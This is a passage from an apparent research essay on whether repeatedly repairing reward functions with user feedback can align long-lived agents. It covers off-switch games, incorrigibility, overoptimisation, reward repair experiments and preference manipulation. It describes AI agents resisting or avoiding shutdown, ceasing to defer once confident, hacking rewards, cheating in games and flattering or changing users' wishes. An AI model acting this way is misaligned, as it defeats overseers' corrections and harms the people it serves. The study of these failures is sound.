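Tampering with inputs needs a different remedy, which could be to make reward depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on raw readings. The coach knows that the dog is wearing the tracker, so such a reward function could withhold reward. In Byrnes's terms this would be a non-behaviorist reward, and it has the difficulty he describes, because somebody must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal the truth.

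All these results describe what an agent would gain under its stated objective. Training could still produce an agent that pursues a different objective, as in goal misgeneralization.

### Which version of the loop qualifies

Silver and Sutton's short description fits several of these designs. In the simplest version, an agent has one long stream of experience and learns to expect whatever reward arrives, both before and after each update to its reward function. Such an agent would gain from steering the updates towards rewards that are easy to earn.

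The proposed fine-tuning could also work with an agent that plans using the current reward network and ignores future changes to it. This version comes closest to meeting Everitt and colleagues' conditions without changing the proposal much. The agent would have no reason to resist an update as such.

But the same problem can return at the upper level if it searches for whatever reward function produces the most satisfied users, as the chapter's footnote suggests. As with the sedative, the upper level would keep any weights that happened to raise the user's ratings, for instance by making the coach flatter her, even if the coach had no motive to influence those ratings.

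In the version Silver describes on a podcast, an agent uses people's signals of distress and happiness to help support their well-being, which is closer to learning about a fixed goal. This design could be uninfluenceable if someone specified in advance how those signals relate to well-being, but neither Silver nor the chapter does.

### Assistance games and the off switch

An assistance game builds the fixed goal into the rules. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game for a human and a robot who receive the same payoff, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. The payoff depends on the situation $s$, the human's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$, and $\theta$, which describes what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them by watching her. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences,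 and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the underlying principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

A robot in this game gains nothing by tricking the human into a good rating, because the rating isn't its payoff. It also has a reason to ask before doing something it is unsure about.

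*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this to shutdown. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and give the human a chance to switch it off. Suppose a fitness coach is considering entering its user in a mountain race. It believes there is a 60% chance that the race would be worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of −10. Entering her without asking is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$ on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it asks, and she always judges correctly, she stops it only if the race would be bad for her, so asking is worth $0.6\times10=6$ on average.

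People make mistakes, so suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever kind of race it is. Asking is then worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times10-0.4e\times10=6-10e$$

This is more than 2 only if $e$ is below 0.4. If the coach expects her to be wrong more often than that, it should enter her without asking. More generally, if the coach is at least 50% sure that the race is good for her, and the possible gain and loss are equal, it should ask only when she is less likely than the coach to be wrong.

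Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a human who always decides correctly. Deferring to her is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could turn out well or badly. Deferring helps because her decision is evidence about whether the plan is good. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would have no advantage over the better of the other two options.

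*The Off-Switch Game* also considers a human who errs less often when more is at stake. It finds that whether the robot should let her switch it off depends on how uncertain the robot is about what she wants, relative to how prone she is to mistakes. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer him an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

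Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making the robot so uncertain about the goal that it always defers also makes it less useful, because it can't tell which plans are worth proposing. The loss grows with the number of available actions.

### When the agent's model is wrong

The argument for deference assumes that the agent has the right kind of uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates the effect of a programming error with a system that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if the person has one goal and −50 if she has the other, and the two goals are equally likely. In one system out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54.

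The faulty system always takes the risky action, whatever it learns about her goal. She loses 50 half the time as a result, which reduces the average result across all systems by 2.5 per game. Nobody can gain more than 2 in any game, so the average result is negative. Ordering the faulty system to shut down doesn't help, because it expects to do better by continuing.

Carey then has the developers hard-code obedience to a shutdown order. The average rises to 0.9, because the working systems earn 1 and the person stops the faulty ones in time. But a faulty system will avoid situations where the order might come if it can. Rewarding systems for shutting down makes working ones shut down too. If the reward exactly equals what they would have earned by continuing, a faulty system lets the person stop it when avoiding the order would bring slightly less reward than complying, and avoids the order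 when that would bring slightly more.

He concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small part that developers can verify, because it is needed when everything else has failed. This seems to me like sound engineering, though his own examples show that a system can still avoid even a reliable switch.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that infers a person's goal from her orders. If its model is right and she sometimes makes mistakes, it serves her better than a robot that obeys every order. But it obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something she cares about. The fitness coach had this problem once it could overtrain or sedate its user, since no positive weights on its three signals favoured sound coaching. If the user's doctor ordered sound coaching, the coach would conclude that the doctor had made a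 mistake.

Milli and colleagues found that irrelevant extra features in a robot's model make it more obedient, so they recommend giving it a richer model than it seems to need. They also propose a test based on a person's first order, which a robot using a particular simple estimate of her goal should nearly always obey. If the robot wouldn't obey, its model is probably missing something, and it should fall back on obedience. This test could catch the coach's error, but Carey's point still applies to errors that nobody has designed a check for.

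*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. For a very wide class of models of how people behave, even arbitrarily small errors about their behaviour, or about how much they discount the future, can remove the guarantee that the inference is sound. This makes the designer's assumptions about people hard to rely on, though it doesn't mean that the inference will usually fail.

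*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more philosophical objection that an assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but assumes that she has one. If some of her values can't be compared on a single scale, as Isaiah Berlin argued, there is no true $\theta$ to find. A user torn between training for a race and spending evenings with her children may have no underlying rate at which she would trade one for the other. An agent could still learn that she wants to make such choices herself, but the standard game gives it no special reason to consider that possibility.

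Even an agent with the right goal may resist shutdown if it knows something the person doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports this result from work on *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). For example, a coaching agent might know that an alarming heart-rate reading came from a loose sensor, and expect the reading to make its user stop a good exercise plan. The agent could tell her, but it may know things that it can't easily explain or that she has no reason to believe.

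### Fully updated deference

Suppose the agent has a good model and learns quickly. When the coach was 60% sure about the race, it would ask the user as long as she was wrong no more than 40% of the time. Once it is 99% sure, it asks only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time. Hardly anyone is that reliable, so the coach stops asking.

LessWrong's entry on *updated deference* describes the problem of fully updated deference. People might persuade an uncertain agent to shut down because they know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. But the agent may do better by watching them until it has learned everything they can teach it, after which it has no further reason to defer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the objection came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, in response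 to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The post gives the example of an AI that is determined to fill the universe with paperclips and unsure only about people's favourite colour, so answering its questions would not save anyone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot's incentive to defer disappears as its uncertainty shrinks. They add that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise treats the incentive to defer as dependent on how the agent gets its information, on well-calibrated uncertainty and on a sufficiently rational person.

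One reply is that an agent which has learned the right goal no longer needs correcting. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the robot's obedience fell until it followed only the best orders, and the person was better off as a result. This is a good answer if the agent considered the right goal as a possibility. If it didn't, it may become just as confident in a wrong goal, which is when people want an off switch.

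An agent should also defer for longer when the stakes are high. Suppose the coach is 99% sure, but a bad race would lose its user 500 points instead of 10. It should ask her as long as she is wrong less than about 34% of the time. High stakes have this effect only if the agent recognises how bad the outcome could be. People's goals may also keep changing, which would give the agent more to learn, but the standard assistance game assumes that $\theta$ stays the same.

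Another option is to rank an agent's objectives so that success on a lower one can never make up for a failure on a higher one. *The Oversight Game* describes a 2025 proposal by Nayebi that does this and provably meets criteria for accepting correction, without requiring the agent to be unsure what people want. Designers would still have to define the higher objectives correctly.

### A test in Minecraft

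For years researchers could solve assistance games only in very small settings, because the robot has to plan for every goal the person might have. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed an exponential factor from the calculation and relaxed the assumption that people are rational. In their larger games, the human's best strategy included teaching the robot by example.

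*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the blueprint. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The pair gains one point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each incorrect change.

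An assistant trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero, which extends AlphaZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, suggests actions, and estimates future reward. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

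Training also required a simulated person, which Laidlaw and colleagues made by recording five people in 18 building sessions and combining imitation of their moves with planning. They compared AssistanceZero with two other assistants. The first predicted the builder's next moves, much as a code-completion tool does, and the second was a version of the first fine-tuned to imitate an expert human assistant. The table shows the results with the simulated builder.

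| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's moves | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it could infer the right height and remove the others.

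This is encouraging evidence that an agent can treat a correction as a clue to a much larger goal, even when its model of people is based on only a few of them. But the study didn't test whether the agent would accept being switched off, and a misplaced block does no lasting harm. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to a two-player game.

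During training, a program had the correct blueprint for every practice house and could score each block against it, an advantage that a fitness coach would lack. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with one model playing a user and another judging whether the assistant completed a task whose description the assistant can't see. A coding assistant could earn its reward by passing hidden tests, which would encourage it to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed. For a goal such as someone's long-term health, a developer would first have to write the hidden description or tests, which again means specifying what the person wants.

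## Whether repeated repairs converge

The fitness coach coached well after two corrections, then switched to a sedative. Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on such corrections bringing the reward closer to what people want, or at least settling on an acceptable one. Their critics expect each correction to lead the agent to another exploit. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) compares the usual cycle of finding and patching exploits to whack-a-mole, in which new gaming tends to appear wherever nobody was monitoring. Some theory addresses whether the cycle can end, and several experiments have run it for a few rounds.

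### When an incomplete reward does unlimited harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a robot whose reward leaves out some of the things a person cares about. The state of the world $s$ has $L$ attributes, and the person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise forever. The robot's reward depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until that reward reaches its maximum.

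Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. With invented starting values, and assuming that no attribute can fall below zero, the system might go through these stages:

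| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

At first the incomplete reward helps a lot. Revenue and engagement gain four points each, while diversity and well-being lose two each. After that, the losses outweigh every further gain, and the designers end up worse off than when they started.

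The loss in this example is limited because the attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility can fall without limit under two conditions. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute omitted from the reward must be able to fall far enough. Suppose the only attributes are $a$ and $b$, with utility $a+b$ and the constraint $e^a+e^b\le 2$. A robot rewarded only for $a$ can never get it above about 0.6931, but it can always get closer to that limit by lowering $b$ further. Raising $a$ from 0.690 to 0.693 lowers $b$ from about −5.1 to −8.1.

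When both conditions hold, the person ends up worse off no matter which attributes she puts in the reward or how the robot optimises it. This resembles Byrnes's claim that every reward function available to the loop is dangerous. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a series of incomplete rewards can succeed even though each one would eventually fail on its own.

### Updates that reach the best outcome

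In the second part of the model, the person checks the world at regular intervals and either keeps the reward, replaces it or turns the robot off. This isn't enough by itself, because the robot could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. The person would have to turn it off immediately to be safe in the worst case.

Updates do help if the robot wastes nothing, so that it gives up diversity only when this buys revenue or engagement. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with the time between checks. The person should then reward the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this an attribute's sensitivity:

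$$\text{sensitivity}_i=\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

$C$ measures resource use and, in the example, is the sum of squares. At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity only 0.07, because revenue is scarce and diversity is plentiful. Rewarding the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement until more attributes are tied for most sensitive than the reward can include. The result may still fall short of the best possible one.

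To guarantee the best outcome, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell limit side effects by requiring the robot to leave every attribute outside its reward unchanged. The person then rewards the most and the least sensitive attributes together, and chooses again after each step. In the example, she might start with revenue and diversity, which go from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, raising true utility from 16 to 18. She then switches to engagement and well-being, which change by the same amounts, and utility reaches 20, the highest possible. The proof holds whenever the attributes have diminishing returns ($U$ is concave) and the resource constraint is well behaved ($C$ is convex).

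The second reward in this example is no more complete than the first, because both cover two of the four attributes. Repairs can therefore converge on a good outcome without producing a complete reward function. This is close to Silver and Sutton's comparison with how people adjust one another's goals.

The guarantee requires much more than Silver and Sutton's proposal provides. The person has to see every attribute and know how much each one matters now, and a satisfaction rating provides neither piece of information. The robot has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard to build. It also must not interfere with the updates. Silver and Sutton's chapter includes the updates but doesn't limit the agent's speed or its side effects.

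*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that an almost correct reward doesn't always produce almost correct behaviour, which makes these conditions harder to do without. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal, but each attempt takes 50 steps, so it averages 2 points a step. If the reward function also mistakenly gives 5 points for every step spent at a stage on the way, the agent scores higher by staying there forever and never reaching the goal, even though the reward is right everywhere else. Someone repairing a reward function therefore can't judge its safety by the size of the remaining error.

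### Measuring the rise and fall

The same rise and fall appears when developers train a language model on a learned reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model instead of people because human judgements would have cost too much. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels, then trained a language model on the smaller models' scores.

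The gold score rose at first and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The distance $d$ measures how far training has moved the language model's answers from its original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant $\alpha$ describes how much the language model gains early on, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model becomes unreliable. According to this formula, the gold score peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain disappears by about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores stayed useful for longer.

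Gao and colleagues also predicted what would happen if developers refitted the reward model during training. If they divide the same distance into $k$ equal rounds and refit before each one, the final score becomes

$$R_k(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Refitting helps because each round stays on the early part of the curve, where the new reward model is still reliable. But going from two rounds to four adds only as much benefit as going from one to two. Refitting also doesn't remove errors that $\alpha$ already reflects, such as random noise in the reward model. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues left these assumptions for others to test.

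Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. One user who answered a comparison a week would need about 38 years to supply that many. A company could pool answers from many users, but the reward would then reflect users' general preferences more than this user's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of feedback but did not find an explicit law for its effect. Such a law would help a designer estimate how much feedback each repair needs.

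### Four rounds of refitting

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what refitting does in practice. Their language model had 410 million parameters, their main reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model again stood in for human judges. In each round, the language model answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model compared the answers, and the researchers fitted a new reward model and trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, nearly always with eight random seeds.

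Refitting the reward model helped. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even beyond that point for every way of combining the feedback, as long as the language model restarted from its original version each round. Fitting each reward model to all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Using only the latest comparisons worked less well, perhaps because the new reward model then had no examples of the exploits corrected in earlier rounds.

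But the gains shrank after three rounds, and every version still had some overoptimisation after four. The average scores also did not show part of the problem. When the language model moved far from the answers in the training data, the distributions of its reward-model scores and gold scores diverged again, even in later rounds.

The restarts were important. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's language model, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score that didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues explain that long training had made the model's answers less varied, which left later rounds little to learn from. Starting each round partway between the old model and the new one brought steady improvement on average, but it didn't fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong.

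This is a problem for Silver and Sutton's long-lived agents. Restarting such an agent would remove its bad habits along with everything it had learned about its user. A developer could save a copy every month and go back only to the last good one, but would need to know when the agent went wrong. Stopping each round earlier would also reduce the damage, and Wolf and colleagues recommend it. In their experiment, the gold score shows when to stop, but a developer with only the reward model's score would see that score keep rising past that point.

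### Correcting a reward someone has written

Silver and Sutton would start with measured signals, which may already make a reward partly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, study a similar situation. They start with a faulty reward that a person has written and learn a correction from preferences. Their four simulated tasks come from an established collection of reward-hacking problems:

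| Task | Fault in the reward | What the agent learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks a slip road so that other cars can't join |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards tomatoes that look watered | Visits a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered |

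Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a learned correction $g$ to the original reward:

$$\hat r_{t+1}=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}+g_t$$

In each round of PBRR, an agent trains on the current reward, and a judge compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A neural network then learns a correction to the reward from all the comparisons so far. PBRR discourages changes where the original reward already ranked the two behaviours correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, it favours lowering the worse behaviour's score over changing the better one's. This should make overcorrection less likely than it was with the fitness coach, where an exact fit to the first three ratings penalised every step the user took.

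After two corrections, PBRR performed much better than every alternative on three tasks and as well as the best one on the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat all of them on all four tasks and did better than the reference policy, which was often poor. Some of the alternatives, including one that learned a reward from scratch, got worse or fluctuated as they received more preferences, because small changes in the reward caused large changes in behaviour. Whether repairs converge therefore depends partly on how the system makes them.

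Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, once a new correction no longer changes the agent's policy, the policy is at least as good as the reference policy. If the agent is a fitness coach, the reference could be the user's routine before she had a coach, so the final policy would leave her no worse off. But the proof assumes error-free preferences based on how far each behaviour falls short of the best possible one. It doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing, or that the final policy will be much better than the reference.

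The experiments generated preferences from the true reward, with some random errors, and averaged each result over only three seeds. The researchers also trained new agents on the finished rewards for longer than they had during the repairs. On the traffic and pandemic tasks, the agents did as well or better. On insulin dosing, they eventually got worse. The repaired insulin reward was good enough for the shorter training used during the repairs, but longer training exposed a fault in it.

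### Patches for language models

A language model has more ways to game a reward than an agent on a simulated motorway. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model on clinical counselling and on creative writing while updating a list of penalties. Every five training steps, a second language model checked 32 recent answers for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and could write one new penalty. A third model checked every answer against the current list, and each penalty that applied took half a point off the answer's score. The system dropped a penalty once the habit no longer appeared in a sample.

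Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever their prompt. Benchmarks that the model hadn't trained on gave these scores over 200 steps:

| Task | Training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
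| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the best scores and cut the later decline by more than half, so they reduced the fault rather than just moving it elsewhere, but they didn't eliminate it. In counselling, the system wrote 20 penalties. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at a low rate, and the list of penalties tended to grow. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered, but this did not prevent reward hacking. The language model that wrote the penalties could compare 32 answers at once, whereas a user who sees only her own conversation may not mind an answer that starts with "Okay".

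Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, report a less encouraging result. They built 72 simulated settings with rules for areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, they took a real regulation and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. A language model proposed strategies, a simulator scored the outcomes, and each successful exploit led to a new rule that later strategies had to obey. Without being told to look for loopholes, the model rediscovered an average of 61% of those the amendments had closed.

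According to Liu and colleagues, this exchange of exploits and patches "does not converge to stability", because each patch redirects the search towards subtler loopholes. But their design makes this outcome more likely, because a patch forbids one strategy without changing how outcomes are scored, and the model earns extra reward whenever it beats the best score so far. If the fitness coach's developers only banned tracker shaking and kept rewarding steps, the coach would also look for another trick. In Silver and Sutton's loop, feedback would change what the agent is rewarded for. The result is therefore stronger evidence against adding prohibitions to a bad reward than against repairing the reward itself.

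Patching has come closest to finishing in programming. Models that learn to fix bugs can sometimes cheat by finding the published fix, for example in a newer release of the same software. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's language models, describes a separate agent that searched the training environments for such exploits and found many that the developers had not seen during training. The developers kept patching until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

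They could inspect a fixed collection of environments without anyone getting hurt, an advantage that a fitness coach's developers would lack. Even so, the result means only that this agent found no more exploits, and a more capable one might find others.

### Habits that outlast a repair

Correcting a reward function doesn't immediately correct the agent's behavior. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compares deleting bad examples from a model's training data with replacing them. Training a language model on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking and 605 harmless examples raised its tendency to hack from 20.9 to 63.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Deleting 151 of the hacking examples made no difference. Replacing them with honest answers to the same tasks lowered the score by 21 points, about half of the increase.

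That reduction has a reported p-value of 0.2, so it may be due to chance. The method also uses written examples instead of a changed reward. If the result holds up, it suggests that showing a model what it should have done works better than removing what it did wrong. A low satisfaction rating marks the behaviour as bad but neither removes it nor shows the agent what to do instead.

An agent that remembers its past could also return to old exploits. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, keeping their memory between games, with the solution hidden where they could find it. The three models that cheated often needed several games to discover the trick, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Nobody corrected the models between games, so the experiment doesn't show that correction would have failed.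 It does suggest that an agent with years of memories might remember an exploit long after its developers had changed the reward, and could use it again if a later change meant it was rewarded once more.

### Agents that improve between repairs

Silver and Sutton's supporters can claim that repeated repair improved agents in several quite different experiments, and that even a crude starting reward could be worth correcting. Critics can reply that some overoptimisation remained in every version of Wolf and colleagues' refitting, and that the repaired insulin reward failed under longer training. These results don't settle Byrnes's objection about agents that can plan around repairs, because none of the experiments followed a long-lived agent whose abilities grew from one repair to the next.

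Gao and colleagues provide a little evidence on whether more capable models exploit a reward model more. They compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters on the same reward model. The larger one started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between the two scores was also about the same, so the larger model didn't exploit the reward model more. However, they tested only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its reward deliberately. They warn that their curves may no longer hold for models that are. They also cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, from which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took their four tasks. That study found abrupt changes in behaviour in some settings.

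Researchers could test this more directly by repairing the reward until the agent behaved well, then giving the agent a larger network, a better world model or new tools, and training it again on the repaired reward. If the repairs still prevented the old exploits and each upgrade revealed fewer new ones, that would support Silver and Sutton. If each upgrade revealed as many as the last, developers would have to keep repairing the reward for as long as they kept improving the agent. Researchers could begin with simulated tasks like the insulin problem, where they already know the true reward and a mistake harms no patient.

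## Whether user feedback stays trustworthy when agents are trained on it

In most of the repair experiments, the feedback came from a program or a fixed model, which would have rated the same behaviour the same way regardless of the agent's earlier actions. A person's rating can change with their mood, what they have grown used to and what the agent has told them. Silver and Sutton propose using users' satisfaction to correct the reward function, so anything that raises satisfaction without improving the result also changes what the agent learns.

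### Praise depends on what people expect

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between punishment and praise, which the researchers coded from −50 to 50.

The researchers had scripted the dog's moves. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on which group the trainer was in. In the third round every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. The trainers then judged an identical first step quite differently:

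| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a worse dog tended to praise the step, and the others tended to criticise it. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

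$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and then carries on as usual, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the reward it can expect if it simply carries on as usual. Suppose a fitness-coaching agent's usual sessions are worth 5 to its user. If it tries a session worth 7, her feedback is +2. Once all its sessions are worth 7, her feedback falls to 0. If its usual sessions later improve to 9, a session worth 7 gets −2.

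This is a sensible way to teach, because it tells the learner which direction to move in, but it causes trouble if a system treats the feedback as a measure of how good things are. After months of overtraining, the user might rate sound coaching 8 out of relief, then rate it 5 half a year later because she has come to expect it. A reward model fitted to both ratings would show a decline that never happened, and the system might change weights that were already right. An agent that maximised her praise could also do well by lapsing and recovering, as long as the recovery gained more praise than the lapse lost. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents trained on people's feedback as if it were reward often fell into loops of this general kind.

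MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback works better as a comment on the agent's behaviour than as a quantity to maximise. Their algorithm, COACH, uses each comment to make the agent's recent actions more or less likely, and they used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours. They prove that COACH reaches a local optimum if people's feedback follows the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour. Silver and Sutton could interpret feedback this way, but satisfaction would then no longer be an overall objective in the sense of their footnote, because perfect behaviour would eventually earn a rating of zero.

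A rating also omits the reasons behind it. *Experience Is More Than Reward* points out that a failed software test, an error message and a colleague's explanation can all come from one mistake, yet each teaches something different. Silver and Sutton's reward network could still receive a user's reasons, but only if she states them in her conversations with the agent.

### When the agent can change what people want

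The virtual dog changed its trainers' expectations but not their wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers agents that can change both. In one of its examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should follow.

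Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than nagging her about her diet. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Her high ratings are sincere, and she would defend the assistant against criticism, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first set it up.

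An assistance game assumes that a person's goal, $\theta$, stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it change over time and let the agent's actions affect the change. One natural objective is then to add up the reward at each step as the person judges it at that step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The paper illustrates the result with Bob, who doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for the first one it shows him, because he hates it. But seeing it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. The system's total is zero after two and positive after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

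Scoring everything by Bob's original wishes, $\theta_0$, would protect him here, but it fails in other cases. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his wishes, the system would keep him one even if he began to have doubts. And if someone's greatest ambition is to be a poet, a system that scores by that ambition might push them into a life they turn out to hate, and keep them there.

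Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious drawback in every one:

| What the agent maximises | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Reward at each moment, as the person judges it at that moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Reward as she judges it at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Reward as she would have judged it at the start | It can lock in old wishes or make her miserable |
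| Reward as she would judge it if the agent had left her alone | It gives up on helping her improve her wishes, and can still change them for the worse |
| Reward at each moment, without altering how her wishes develop | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| Only the next moment's reward | It loses long-term planning and can still manipulate her |
| Reward as judged by one version of her that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the agent may still lead her away from that version |
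| Improvements that every version of her prefers to having no agent | Often only inaction qualifies |

The fourth row resembles the remedy that Armstrong and colleagues proposed, in which the agent aims for what people would have said without its interference. This removes some bad incentives, but a user may want the agent to influence her. For example, she might hire a fitness coach because she hopes to come to enjoy running, which she wouldn't if left alone.

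Making the agent more short-sighted doesn't reliably help either. A system that planned only one step ahead wouldn't convert Bob, but it would serve clickbait, which gets the user's attention but eventually loses their trust. A system with a longer horizon would avoid the clickbait but convert Bob. Silver and Sutton want agents that plan over months or years, and such agents would have more time to gain reward from changing people.

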